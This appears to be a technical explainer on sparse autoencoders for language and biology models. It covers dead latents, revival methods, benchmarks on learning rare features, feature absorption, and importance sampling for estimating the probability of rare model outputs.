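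The share of latents that die by ReLU follows from γ and the number of tokens sampled, N. Each encoder direction starts as a random unit vector in d dimensions. Across latents, the shift is then approximately normal with standard deviation ‖μ‖/√d. Across tokens, one latent's signal is approximately normal with standard deviation s = ‖σ‖/√d.

A latent with a shift of −t fires when its signal exceeds t. The expected number of firings is N × (1 − Φ(t/s)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Simon and colleagues count the latent as dead if this number is below 1, so the boundary is at

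t = C × s, with C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N)

The standard deviation of the shift is γ times s, so the share of latents with a shift below −C × s is

P(dead by ReLU) = Φ(−C/γ)

The dimension d cancels out, so the formula applies to small and large models alike.

Under TopK the bar is higher than zero. When γ is large, the shifts decide the ranking and nearly the same k latents win on every token. With n latents in total, the bar lies at t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n) standard deviations of the shift, and

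P(dead by TopK) ≈ Φ(t_k − C/γ)

This second formula covers every latent that never reaches the top k, including those that never become positive. It becomes accurate when γ is above about 3. For 8,192 latents with 64 active on each token, t_k is 2.42 and the two formulas give:

| γ | ReLU, 100,000 samples | ReLU, 10 million samples | TopK, 100,000 samples | TopK, 10 million samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
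| 2 | 1.7% | 0.5% | – | – |
| 5 | 20% | 15% | 94% | 92% |
| 15 | 39% | 36% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| 30 | 44% | 43% | 98.9% | 98.8% |

As γ grows, the share of latents dead from ReLU approaches 50%, because half of all random directions point away from the mean. The share dead from TopK approaches 1 − k/n, or 99.2% here, when TopK selects the same 64 latents on every input.

The formula counts a latent as dead if its expected count on N tokens is below 1, which means its density is below 1/N. Since a normal distribution has no upper limit, every such latent would fire eventually. At γ = 5, the predicted dead share falls from 20% on 100,000 samples to 8% on a trillion, so about 60% of the latents counted as dead on the smaller sample have densities above one in a trillion. At γ = 15, the share falls only from 39% to 32%, so most of the latents counted as dead on the smaller sample would be expected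 to fire less than once in a trillion samples.

### The formula on real models

Simon and colleagues compared γ with death rates in untrained autoencoders for 454 combinations of model and layer, covering language, vision, protein and genome models. The rank correlation was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK, where 1 would mean that γ ranked every combination in the same order as its death rate. These correlations are high, especially given that they fitted nothing to the data.

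A few tokens with very large activations can distort γ by inflating σ, which makes the shift look unimportant, although a token's overall size doesn't affect which latents rank highest on it. Simon and colleagues therefore rescale the tokens to similar lengths before measuring γ. Without this step, the correlation within the vision model DINOv3-7B was −0.61, the opposite sign from the one expected.

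Heavy tails make the formula predict too many deaths. In some layers of the protein models ESM3 and ESM2-650M, death by ReLU was 5% to 15% lower than predicted. For example, a latent whose shift is six standard deviations of its signal below zero would have a density of 10⁻⁹ under a normal distribution, so it should be silent on 100,000 tokens. In one layer of ESM3, several of those tokens would activate it, making its real density more than ten thousand times higher. Simon and colleagues can predict where this will happen from the kurtosis of the activations, a standard measure of how heavy the tails are. Layers with normal kurtosis matched the formula to within 1%.

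### From the first step to a trained dictionary

The formula describes an autoencoder before training. Once training starts, a dead latent's chance of becoming active again depends on how it died. Simon and colleagues tracked latents that died in two different ways, using artificial data with γ = 20.

Latents that TopK did not select received no gradient, but they recovered within about 200,000 steps. The selected latents did receive gradient, and once they had learned to reconstruct the mean, their activations shrank and other latents moved into the top k.

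Latents with permanently negative pre-activations recovered much more slowly, because they depended on the shared bias b approaching the mean μ, which removes the shift. With the bias frozen, these latents never recovered. Even when trained, the bias had reached only about 90% of the mean after 2 million steps. With γ at 30 or more, it had reached 50% to 70%, and 75% to 90% of latents were still dead. The bias is slow partly because the encoder weights learn the mean first, which leaves little error for the bias to correct.

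γ alone doesn't determine the final death rate. AlphaFold3 and one layer of ESM3 both had a γ of about 15, and about 98% of latents were dead at the start in each. After the same amount of training, the share was still 98% for AlphaFold3 but 83% for ESM3. AlphaFold3's average activation was about 160 times larger, so the bias had much further to go.

Training can also kill latents that started out alive. Falling activations let some latents into the top k but push others below zero. At γ = 20, these new deaths offset half of the recovery from death by TopK. In another experiment, a strong sparsity penalty killed about 80% of latents in an autoencoder that started with none dead. High learning rates can also kill latents. Researchers therefore can't assume that γ explains a silent latent in a trained dictionary.

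### Mean-centering

Starting the shared bias at the mean makes the shift zero from the first step, because the pre-activation becomes e · (x − μ). In Simon and colleagues' experiments, mean-centering cut the share of latents dead at the start from 83% to almost none on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. They changed only the offset, so this is strong evidence for their explanation.

The latents that centring saved were useful. The researchers checked how many of 187 known biological concepts each autoencoder could detect with at least one latent. A centred autoencoder with 2,048 latents detected 100, while an uncentred one with 8,192 latents detected 73.

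Centering with the ordinary mean can leave more latents dead if a few tokens have extreme activations. In one layer of the language model ModernBERT, 55% of latents were dead without centering, 89% with the ordinary mean, and none with the geometric median, which is less sensitive to outliers. Centering also fails when the activations vary in very few directions. In the genome model Evo1, four of 4,096 directions account for 99% of the variance, and TopK always selects the few latents aligned with them. After centering, 73% of latents were still dead at the start. Rescaling the activations so that they vary equally in every direction reduced this to zero.

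Bricken and colleagues had already centered activations by initializing the bias at the geometric median, and Gao and colleagues did the same. Without other countermeasures, Gao's GPT-2 autoencoders still had many silent latents, so a shifted mean is unlikely to explain them.

### Three ways to revive a latent

Researchers tried to reverse these deaths before anyone had explained them. One method, resampling, resets a silent latent's weights. Bricken and colleagues measured the reconstruction error on 819,200 random inputs and drew one input for each silent latent, with probability proportional to the square of the error. They scaled that input to length 1 and used it as the latent's new decoder direction. They gave the encoder vector the same direction, at a fifth of the average encoder length among live latents, and set the latent's own bias to zero. They also cleared the optimiser's memory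 of past gradients for these weights. Resampling caused sudden jumps in the loss, and training broke down if they did it too often.

In January 2024, Anthropic introduced ghost gradients. The method flags any latent that hasn't fired for 2 million tokens and runs the flagged latents through the autoencoder a second time, with an exponential function in place of ReLU. The exponential is positive even for a negative pre-activation, so every flagged latent gets a gradient. The method scales the flagged latents' combined output to half the length of the main autoencoder's error and measures how well it matches that error. It then scales the resulting loss to the size of the main loss and adds the two. This pushes the flagged latents towards reconstructing what the other latents miss.

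The third method is AuxK, an auxiliary loss from Gao and colleagues. It decodes the strongest flagged latents into an estimate ê of the error x − x̂ and adds a small multiple of ‖(x − x̂) − ê‖² to the loss. AuxK increases computation by about 10%, whereas ghost gradients roughly double it.

Neither method solves death by ReLU when γ is high. AuxK passes the flagged latents through ReLU, so a latent with a negative pre-activation gets no gradient from it. Simon and colleagues found that AuxK mainly kept other latents' pre-activations from falling below zero during training. Ghost gradients do reach negative latents, but at a pre-activation of −10 the exponential is about 0.00005, and the researchers suspect that such a gradient is too weak to help. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026), a study of vision-language models, replaced the ReLU in AuxK with a version that lets a small gradient through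 for negative values, which gave a gradient to latents that had received none.

Whether latents need reviving also depends on the rest of the training recipe. Anthropic reported in February 2024 that ghost gradients were a big improvement on one-layer models but made little difference in early tests on larger ones. In March, after fixing bugs and changing other settings, Anthropic said several of its earlier improvements no longer helped. A later Anthropic recipe, published in the Transformer Circuits Thread, used neither resampling nor ghost gradients because under 1% of latents were dead at the end of training.

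### A rare latent flagged too early

All three methods can flag a working latent, but their different windows make this more or less likely:

| Method | Window | Chance of a flag at density 10⁻⁷ | Chance of a flag at density 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling, Bricken and colleagues | 102 million | practically 0 | 36% |
| AuxK, Gao and colleagues | 10 million | 37% | 90% |
| Ghost gradients, Anthropic | 2 million | 82% | 98% |

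These figures assume independent tokens and a constant density.

After resampling erases a rare latent, the autoencoder is unlikely to get it back soon. A feature with a density of 10⁻⁸ has less than a 1% chance of appearing among the 819,200 inputs considered for the new direction, so the replacement will almost always represent something more common. If inputs that the latent used to reconstruct do appear, their large error should make them good candidates.

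Ghost gradients gradually change a flagged latent's existing weights instead of resetting them. The latent gets a gradient on every token, and nearly all tokens are unrelated to the rare feature it detects. The longer that feature goes without appearing, the further the latent can drift towards the reconstruction errors on ordinary text.

AuxK is gentler because it gives no gradient to latents with negative pre-activations, but this also makes it weak against death by ReLU. A clean detector of a rare phrase has a negative pre-activation on ordinary text, so AuxK doesn't train it there. When the phrase appears, the latent fires and is no longer flagged as dead. A detector with weakly positive pre-activations on ordinary text has less protection, because AuxK trains it on the errors of those tokens whenever it ranks among the strongest flagged latents. Letting gradients through for negative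 values, as in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, helps latents that can't fire, but it also disturbs clean detectors of rare features.

In February 2024, Anthropic reported a programming error that had marked every latent as dead for the first part of training and applied ghost gradients to all of them. Fixing the error made the training loss worse. This is some indirect evidence that wrongly flagging latents early in training does little harm to the average loss. But rare latents contribute so little to this average that it provides almost no information about them.

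Revival can also change which densities a researcher sees. Gao and colleagues call 10⁻⁷ "in some sense the minimum density" in their autoencoders, because rarer latents are repeatedly flagged and trained. They found no separate cluster of very rare latents like the one Bricken and colleagues reported. AuxK may have prevented such a cluster, but Gao and colleagues counted over only 15 million tokens, which could hardly have shown densities far below 10⁻⁷.

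Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found latents that barely fired on artificial data, despite an auxiliary loss. The problem was worst when few latents could be active at once. They suspect that training had settled on a poor solution, so at least some latents that rarely fire aren't worth protecting.

A direct test would plant a rare feature in artificial data, wait until a latent detects it, and then withhold the feature until the latent is flagged as dead. The closest published experiment is in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), where training recipes that included resampling or a guaranteed minimum of firings recovered more of the rare planted features. Those recipes also changed the learning rate and the sparsity setting, so the gain may not come from the revival methods. The experiment also measures only the final autoencoder, so it doesn't show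 how many working latents were lost during training.

Another approach is to avoid dead latents from the start. A recipe in the Transformer Circuits Thread sets each latent's bias so that about 10,000 latents fire on each input when training begins. It also adds a small loss that gives a latent a gradient whenever it is inactive. This method doesn't require flagging latents as dead, but a rare latent is inactive on nearly every token, so it receives the extra gradient almost constantly.

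### How far a silent latent is from firing

The encoder already computes every latent's pre-activation on every token, so tracking the maximum requires storing only one extra number per latent. A latent's margin is the distance between this maximum and the threshold. Simon and colleagues plotted these maxima during training. For latents that were dead by ReLU, the maxima rose slowly towards zero as the bias learned the mean, but stayed flat when the bias was frozen. The firing count was zero in both cases, even though the latents were recovering when the bias could learn.

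Under TopK the threshold changes from token to token, so a silent latent may not come closest to firing on the token where its pre-activation peaks. The useful measure is the smallest gap, across all tokens, between its pre-activation and the k-th highest. In the example with five latents, G's pre-activation peaks on token 1, where it falls 1.1 short of the top two, but on token 2 it falls only 1.0 short.

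Margins can distinguish latents that have the same upper bound under the rule of three. Suppose two latents have normally distributed pre-activations with means of −6 and −12, and both have a standard deviation of 1 and a threshold of zero. After 10 million silent tokens, the rule of three puts both densities below 3 × 10⁻⁷. The first latent's maximum pre-activation would be around −0.8 and the second's around −6.8. If the distributions really are normal, the first has a density of about 10⁻⁹ and the second will practically never fire.

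That condition matters a great deal, because the same reasoning was wrong by a factor of more than ten thousand in the ESM3 layer with heavy tails. Estimates of rare model outputs require similar extrapolation.

A good detector should also have a large margin on text that doesn't contain its feature. Suppose the first latent's pre-activation jumps to +4 on a particular trigger phrase. In a sample without the phrase, its maximum would still be −0.8, the same as if it detected nothing. A detector whose pre-activation averages −12 on ordinary text would look even more dead. A small margin is therefore good evidence that a latent could fire on slightly different text, but a large margin is only weak evidence that it couldn't.

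The weights can sometimes prove that a latent is dead. With encoder direction e, its own bias c and shared bias b, a latent's pre-activation can't exceed

‖e‖ × ‖x − b‖ + c

which it reaches only if x − b points exactly along e. Gao and colleagues scale every input to length 1, so ‖x − b‖ is at most 1 + ‖b‖. If ‖e‖ × (1 + ‖b‖) + c is zero or less, the latent can't fire on any text whatsoever.

Few latents are likely to be such clear cases, because this bound allows for activations that the model may never produce. For example, a latent might have a shift of −10 and an encoder direction of length 1, where each dimension of the activation has a standard deviation of about 1. With 50 dimensions, x − μ has a typical length of about 7, which is too short to lift the pre-activation above zero. With 4,096 dimensions, the typical length is 64, so an activation pointing in the right direction would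 easily make the latent fire. But if activations are normally distributed, the chance that any given token produces one that makes the latent fire is about 10⁻²³.

If a latent has never fired, an auditor can still read the passages where its pre-activation is highest. The auditor could also test it on a chosen subject by writing passages with and without a suspected trigger and checking whether its pre-activation is consistently higher on the first group. Gao and colleagues did something similar for 61 classification tasks, predicting the label from each latent's pre-activation, which doesn't require the latent to fire. In a large dictionary, some latents will pass a small test by luck. With 10 passages of each kind, a latent that ranks them at random has a 1 in 184,756 chance of separating them perfectly, so a dictionary of 131,072 latents would produce 0.7 false matches on average. With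 20 of each, the average falls to about 0.000001.

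## Whether autoencoders learn rare features

An auditor can find the latent for a rare feature only if training produced one. Researchers test whether it did by planting features in artificial data, or by checking for latents that represent concepts a language model clearly knows.

### 16,384 planted features

In February 2026, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso published SynthSAEBench, a set of artificial activations with 768 numbers each. They gave each of its 16,384 features a random direction, then adjusted the directions slightly to reduce overlap. Each feature also has a firing probability, which ranges from 0.4 for the most common feature to 0.0005 for the rarest.

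To create an activation, the generator draws a number for each feature from a normal distribution, and the feature fires if its number exceeds a threshold. For the rarest feature, the threshold is 3.3 standard deviations. The generator then adds up the directions of the features that fired, each scaled by a random strength that averages between 4 and 5. About 34 features fire in each activation.

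Real features are related to one another, so the planted ones are too. The draws are slightly correlated, and 10,880 of the features are arranged in trees. A child feature such as "golden retriever" can fire only when its parent, "dog", does, and two children of the same parent never fire together.

After training an autoencoder, the researchers pair its decoder directions one to one with the planted directions to maximize total cosine similarity. The match score is the average similarity of the pairs. The researchers also test whether each latent detects the feature closest to it. For example, if a feature fires on 500 samples and its latent fires on 400, of which 300 are correct, the latent has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.6, and an F1 score of 0.67.

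A latent counts as dead if it never fires on a million test samples. The rarest planted feature fires on about 500 of them. Even a latent that detected this feature only 1% of the time would have less than a 1% chance of never firing during the test. A dead latent is therefore almost certainly not a working detector of any planted feature, but the same test can't rule out a working detector in a language model. The latents that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found firing less than once in a million samples are also not reliable detectors of any single feature, because no planted feature is that rare.

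With the recommended 4,096 latents, at least three quarters of the features can't have a latent of their own. The best design, Matryoshka, trains nested groups of latents so that each group can reconstruct the activation by itself, and its average F1 peaked at about 0.88. Simple supervised classifiers, trained on the same activations to detect the 4,096 most common features, averaged an F1 of 0.97. Neither result separates rare features from common ones, so the benchmark's first results mostly show how well autoencoders learn features in general.

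### One latent for every feature

*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (October 2026) directly tested whether autoencoders learn rare features by giving each one 16,384 latents, one for every planted feature. It also introduced a method called BeFOND.

BeFOND has no encoder. It starts with an estimate of which latents are active and revises it several times. Once one latent accounts for part of an activation, overlapping latents get less credit for that part. The researchers compare this to finding a wet lawn, which could mean rain or a sprinkler. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less so.

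BeFOND also rescales the decoder's updates to cancel the effect of frequency. In ordinary training, a latent's decoder direction improves only on inputs where the latent is active, so its average update is proportional to its density. The most common feature in SynthSAEBench fires 800 times as often as the rarest. The researchers calculate that plain gradient descent would therefore take at least 800 times as long to learn the slowest direction as the fastest. Adam, the optimiser that most autoencoders use, lowers this ratio to at least 28 in a simplified version of the problem.

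The researchers trained every method on about 200 million samples and tested it on a million others. "Rare F1" is the average F1 for the least common quarter of features.

| Method | Dead latents | Match score | F1, all features | Rare F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 8,092 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| BatchTopK | 1,672 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Matryoshka | 5,159 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| ReLU | 149 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
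| BatchTopK, modified | 504 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Mean-field | 570 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| JumpReLU, modified | 367 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Matching Pursuit | 2 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Matryoshka, modified | 495 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| BeFOND | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The figures for the modified versions come from one run each, and the other figures are averages over three runs. Matching Pursuit picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. The mean-field method updates its estimates much as BeFOND does but trains its decoder with Adam.

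The modifications combined resampling or a guaranteed minimum of firings with other changes to training, and they raised rare F1 by 0.29 to 0.54. The researchers also split the features into five frequency bands. The gains reached the rarest band, but BeFOND still had the highest F1 and coverage in all five. Coverage is the share of features that matched a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

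Autoencoders can therefore learn rare features in principle, at least at these frequencies, but the common designs learned them far less well with ordinary training.

### Dead latents and missed features

Methods with fewer dead latents tend to have a higher rare F1, with a rank correlation of 0.81 across the ten rows of the table. Much of that correlation comes from the worst performers. Among the seven methods with fewer than 1,000 dead latents, it is 0.46, which is weak evidence with so few methods. For example, the ReLU autoencoder had fewer dead latents than the modified Matryoshka (149 versus 495) but a lower rare F1 (0.52 versus 0.85).

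Dead latents limit what a dictionary can detect, because a dead latent scores zero on the feature paired with it. The rarest quarter contains 4,096 features, so even if all 149 dead ReLU latents were paired with rare features, they would lower rare F1 by only 0.04. The actual shortfall from a perfect score is 0.48, so nearly all of it comes from live latents that detect their features badly. For unmodified BatchTopK, dead latents can account for at most 0.41 of a shortfall of 0.70. In the JumpReLU autoencoder, where half of the latents were dead, they could account for the whole shortfall.

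The modified BatchTopK must have improved latents that were already alive, as well as reviving dead ones. It had 1,073 fewer dead latents than the unmodified run with the same random seed, and its F1 averaged over all features was 0.24 higher. Reviving 1,073 of 16,384 latents could add at most 0.07 to that average, even if each became a perfect detector.

Dead counts are even less informative when there are fewer latents than features. The same researchers trained dictionaries of 4,096 latents on the 16,384 features. The ReLU dictionaries had no dead latents in any of three runs, but their average match score was only 0.60. The Matryoshka dictionaries had about 50 dead latents per run and scored 0.76.

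A dictionary with no dead latents can still consist mostly of duplicates. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) applied a related method, sparse coding, to CLIP, a model that links images with text. The simplest version had 9,270 duplicates, and only a quarter of its units were usable. The full version had one duplicate. Neither version had any dead units, so dead counts alone would not distinguish them.

Many dead latents are a reason to expect that the dictionary is missing rare features, but having few is only weak evidence that it includes them.

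### How far the planted features resemble real ones

The biggest difference is in frequency. The rarest planted feature fires on one sample in 2,000. In the largest autoencoder of Templeton and colleagues, the average feature density was below one token in 110,000, about 55 times rarer. Over 200 million training samples, the rarest planted feature fires about 100,000 times. A feature with a density of 10⁻⁷ would fire 20 times in the same number of tokens and would need a trillion tokens to fire 100,000 times. BeFOND's rare F1 of 0.95 is no evidence that it could learn a feature from 20 examples.

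The planted features are also simpler. Each is a single straight direction, which some concepts in language models may not be. The samples are independent, so a subject never fills a whole document and then disappears for a million tokens. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched the size of the activations to a layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They estimate that the directions overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Google's Gemma-2-2B. They say they don't know how many features a real model has or how strongly those features are correlated.

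Giving every feature its own latent is probably unrealistic too, and it affects which methods score well. Matching Pursuit had the third-best rare F1 in that setting. With only 4,096 latents, it had the best reconstruction but lower match scores than Matryoshka or JumpReLU. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think it exploits the overlap between directions to reconstruct activations without learning the features.

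The researchers describe the benchmark as a lower-bound test, since a design that fails on such convenient artificial data is unlikely to work on a language model. Good results carry over less reliably. On Gemma-2-2B, with 524,288 latents, BeFOND classified text using a single latent with 78.9% accuracy, averaged over 113 tasks, compared with 77.4% for the best ordinary autoencoder trained on the same amount of text. This lead is much smaller than the one on the artificial data, and the researchers didn't choose the tasks to test rare features. BeFOND also took 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK.

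### Reconstruction improves before individual latents settle

Training data limits which features an autoencoder can learn in a real model. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained four autoencoder designs on activations from Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B. They used 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each autoencoder with one trained on 500 million.

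Reconstruction needed little training data. The researchers replaced the language model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and measured how much of the model's ability to predict text remained. On a scale where 1 means no loss, BatchTopK autoencoders for Gemma scored only 0.007 lower after training on 5 million tokens than after 500 million.

The individual latents were much less stable. Ghosh and colleagues paired the latents of each autoencoder with those of the 500-million-token reference, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They called a latent shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities were above 0.7.

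| Model and design | Shared at 5 million tokens | At 25 million | At 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 19% | 25% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1% | 9% | 18% |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 24% | 29% | 32% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 2% | 8% | 15% |

Without the similarity requirement, 67% of Gemma's BatchTopK latents had a consistent partner after 5 million tokens, but a partner can be a poor match. In one loosely aligned pair from the ReLU autoencoders, one latent responded to the word "average" and the other to mathematical formatting such as LaTeX code.

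Rare features could explain part of this gap. A feature with a density of one in a million appears about five times in 5 million tokens and 500 times in 500 million, while common features account for most of the reconstruction from the start. Ghosh and colleagues didn't sort the latents by density, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

The reference isn't a list of true features either. In earlier work the researchers cite, autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting weights learned substantially different latents, so two full-size runs might share far fewer than 100% of their latents.

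Dead latents could even inflate the agreement between runs. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, both latents have the same position in their dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless both runs started from the same weights. If they did, a latent that died at the first step of both runs would never change and would count as perfectly shared. Comparisons of this kind should exclude dead latents.

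### Known concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues tested how rare a concept can be and still have a latent in a dictionary. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude wrote a description of what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether any description specifically named the concept. The researchers tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. They estimated each concept's frequency by searching for its name in text like the training data.

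A concept became more than 50% likely to have a latent once its frequency reached slightly less than one divided by the number of live latents. This threshold was slightly below 10⁻⁶, 4 × 10⁻⁷ and 8 × 10⁻⁸ for the three autoencoders, and it was similar in all four categories. By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to have about a 50% chance of including a latent for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

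The rule counts only live latents, so dead ones reduce coverage. If all 34 million latents in the largest dictionary had been alive and equally useful, its threshold would have been nearly three times lower.

The live count is uncertain for the largest dictionary. The researchers counted live latents on a sample of 10 million tokens, in which a concept at that dictionary's threshold appears only about 0.8 times. A latent that fired only on that concept's name would have a 45% chance of looking dead. However, when the researchers rescaled each autoencoder's results by its number of live latents, the three curves roughly coincided. If most of the silent latents had detected rare words, the largest dictionary should have covered rarer concepts than its live count predicts. The curves' agreement is only weak evidence that most of them didn't, because the difference would have been less than a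 factor of three.

The researchers also looked for latents for the London boroughs. Claude could list every borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

Some of the missing latents may exist. The search covered only the five strongest latents for each phrase, and rare concepts are harder to match to latents. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) concludes that the quality of the matching depends partly on how common a concept is in the data. In its example from an image model, none of the four images retrieved for birds with purple underparts showed such a bird.

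### Knowledge without a latent of its own

A dictionary can carry information about a concept that has no dedicated latent. Templeton and colleagues give the example of a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York state, which together identify New York City. Latents for London, for a part of the city, and for local government could represent a borough in the same way.

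Information about a rare feature can be in the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Templeton and colleagues' autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variance in Claude's activations, so up to 35% could be outside the dictionary. A supervised classifier trained directly on the activations doesn't depend on the dictionary, and on SynthSAEBench such classifiers did better than the best autoencoder's latents. A researcher who can collect examples of a concept can therefore often detect it without using a latent.

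### Latents that skip some of their cases

Even when an autoencoder has a latent for a concept, the latent may not fire on every instance. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied this by looking at whether a word starts with a given letter. One latent in an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It didn't fire on "short", although the model can spell the word. A latent specific to "short" fired instead.

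The "short" latent also carried the information about the letter S. Its direction had about a fifth of the main latent's similarity to the "starts with S" direction, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching it off made the model much less likely to name the correct letter. When the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part from its direction, switching it off had little effect. They call this absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed the general feature.

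Absorption happens because it lowers the autoencoder's sparsity penalty. Suppose the general and the specific feature have perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are present at strength 1. With a separate latent for each, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent pointing along the sum of their directions can reconstruct the same activation with a strength of √2, so the penalty is only 1.41. The autoencoder therefore does better if the specific latent represents both features and the general latent stays off.

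Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four planted features, one firing on 25% of samples and the others on 5% each. When the features were independent, the autoencoder learned all four perfectly. They then made one of the 5% features fire only when the 25% feature did. The latent for the common feature stopped firing whenever that rarer feature was present, which would reduce the latent's density from 25% to 20%. The researchers found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and changing the width or the sparsity didn't eliminate it.

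Learning a rare feature can therefore make a more general latent less reliable on the rare cases. In principle, if specific latents together covered every instance of a general feature, the general latent would never fire, even though its feature was common.

In Ghosh and colleagues' experiments on Gemma-2-2B, ReLU autoencoders trained on 500 million tokens had significantly more absorption than those trained on 5 million. Autoencoders may learn more specific latents from more text, and those latents then absorb general features. For BatchTopK autoencoders, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

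### Training on text about the rare subject

Making a rare subject more common in the training data takes less compute than building a dictionary with a billion latents. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) began with an existing 16,384-latent autoencoder for Gemma-2b. They took about 9,200 tokens of physics papers, used a search model to find 13.9 million tokens of similar text in a general web corpus, and continued training the autoencoder on that text.

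Training on the retrieved text should help because rare features are denser in it. If physics makes up 1% of the general corpus and all of the retrieved text, every physics feature is 100 times as dense in the new training data. If Templeton and colleagues' threshold applied here, 16,384 live latents would cover concepts down to a frequency of about 6 × 10⁻⁵ in the physics text, or 6 × 10⁻⁷ in the general corpus.

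Muhamed and colleagues listed the ten output tokens that each latent most strongly promoted, then checked how many of the tokens in physics papers appeared on at least one list. The specialised autoencoder covered many more of the rare tokens than one given extra training on the whole web corpus, and many of the additional tokens were physics terms. This test measures which words the latents are associated with, but not whether they fire when the concept is present, so it is weaker evidence than F1 on planted features.

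A second experiment tested whether the specialised latents were useful. Muhamed and colleagues retrieved 8 million tokens of text similar to five short biographies and used them to specialise autoencoders for Pythia-70M. They then removed gender-related latents from a classifier that was meant to identify people's professions but had learned to rely on gender. Accuracy for the group that the classifier got wrong most often was 12.5% higher with the specialised latents.

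They also changed the training objective so that rare examples count for more. Ordinary training minimises the average loss. The tilted version minimises

(1/t) × ln(average of exp(t × loss))

where a larger t gives more weight to the worst-reconstructed examples. If three examples have a loss of 1 and a fourth has a loss of 5, the ordinary average is 2. With t = 1 the tilted loss is 3.7, and the fourth example gets 95% of the weight instead of 25%. In Muhamed and colleagues' tests this improved the detection of concepts but made the latents less precise for controlling the model. An activation can also be hard to reconstruct because it is noisy, and the tilted loss gives it extra weight in the same way.

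Targeted training works only for subjects that a researcher has thought of and can illustrate with examples. Ghosh and colleagues tried a method that needs neither, selecting activations that were as far apart as possible. The resulting latents were easier to describe than those from random selection in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction was worse. The method also favoured unusually large activations, which don't necessarily contain rare features. In the 5-million-token selection for Gemma, the selected activations were 29% above the average length.

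## Estimating the probability of rare model behaviours

A language model output that never appears in a sample may be impossible or just rare, in the same way that a latent that never fires in a sample may be dead or just rare. Since 2024, researchers have developed ways to estimate the probability of a rare output without waiting for it to appear by chance. Some of these methods could also be used on silent latents.

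### A probability below the sampling budget

Wu and Hilton set up the problem so that they could check the answers. They defined input distributions, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of Python code, in which each token is independent of the others. The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and always outputs the token with the highest one. All the randomness therefore comes from the input, and the task is to estimate how often the model outputs a chosen target token.

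The experiments used eight input distributions and three small transformers with one, two and four layers. Reference probabilities came from running each model on 2³² (4.3 billion) random inputs, and the target tokens had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could call the model only about 2¹⁶ (65,536) times. A plain random sample of that size has less than a 1% chance of containing a token with probability 10⁻⁷.

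### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more common. If p(x) is an input's probability under the original distribution and q(x) its probability under the new one, each input that produces the output counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1, and every other input counts as 0. The average over all the draws estimates the output's probability under the original distribution.

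Suppose an input has three tokens, each of which is "red" with probability 0.001, and the model outputs the target only if all three are "red". The true probability is 10⁻⁹, so plain sampling would need about a billion inputs to find one case. In the new distribution, each token is "red" with probability 0.5, so one input in eight produces the target. Each of these has a weight of (0.001/0.5)³ = 8 × 10⁻⁹. If 1,000 of 8,000 draws are hits, the estimate is

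1,000 × 8 × 10⁻⁹ / 8,000 = 10⁻⁹

The standard error is only about 3%.

This works because the new distribution favours the right inputs. Now suppose the model also outputs the target whenever the first token is "key", which has a probability of 10⁻⁶ under both distributions. The true probability is then about 10⁻⁶, but 8,000 draws have less than a 1% chance of including "key", so nearly every run would still give 10⁻⁹, which is a thousand times too low. A run that did include it could give an estimate as high as 5 × 10⁻⁴, and these rare high estimates keep the average correct.

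Wu and Hilton tried two ways of choosing the new distribution. ITGIS (Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling) samples tokens independently and increases each token's probability according to how much it raises the target's logit on average. It can miss effects that depend on a combination of tokens, such as a target that appears only when the last two tokens match. MHIS (Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling) can find such combinations because it gives more probability to whole inputs with a high target logit, which it samples using a random walk that changes one token at a time.

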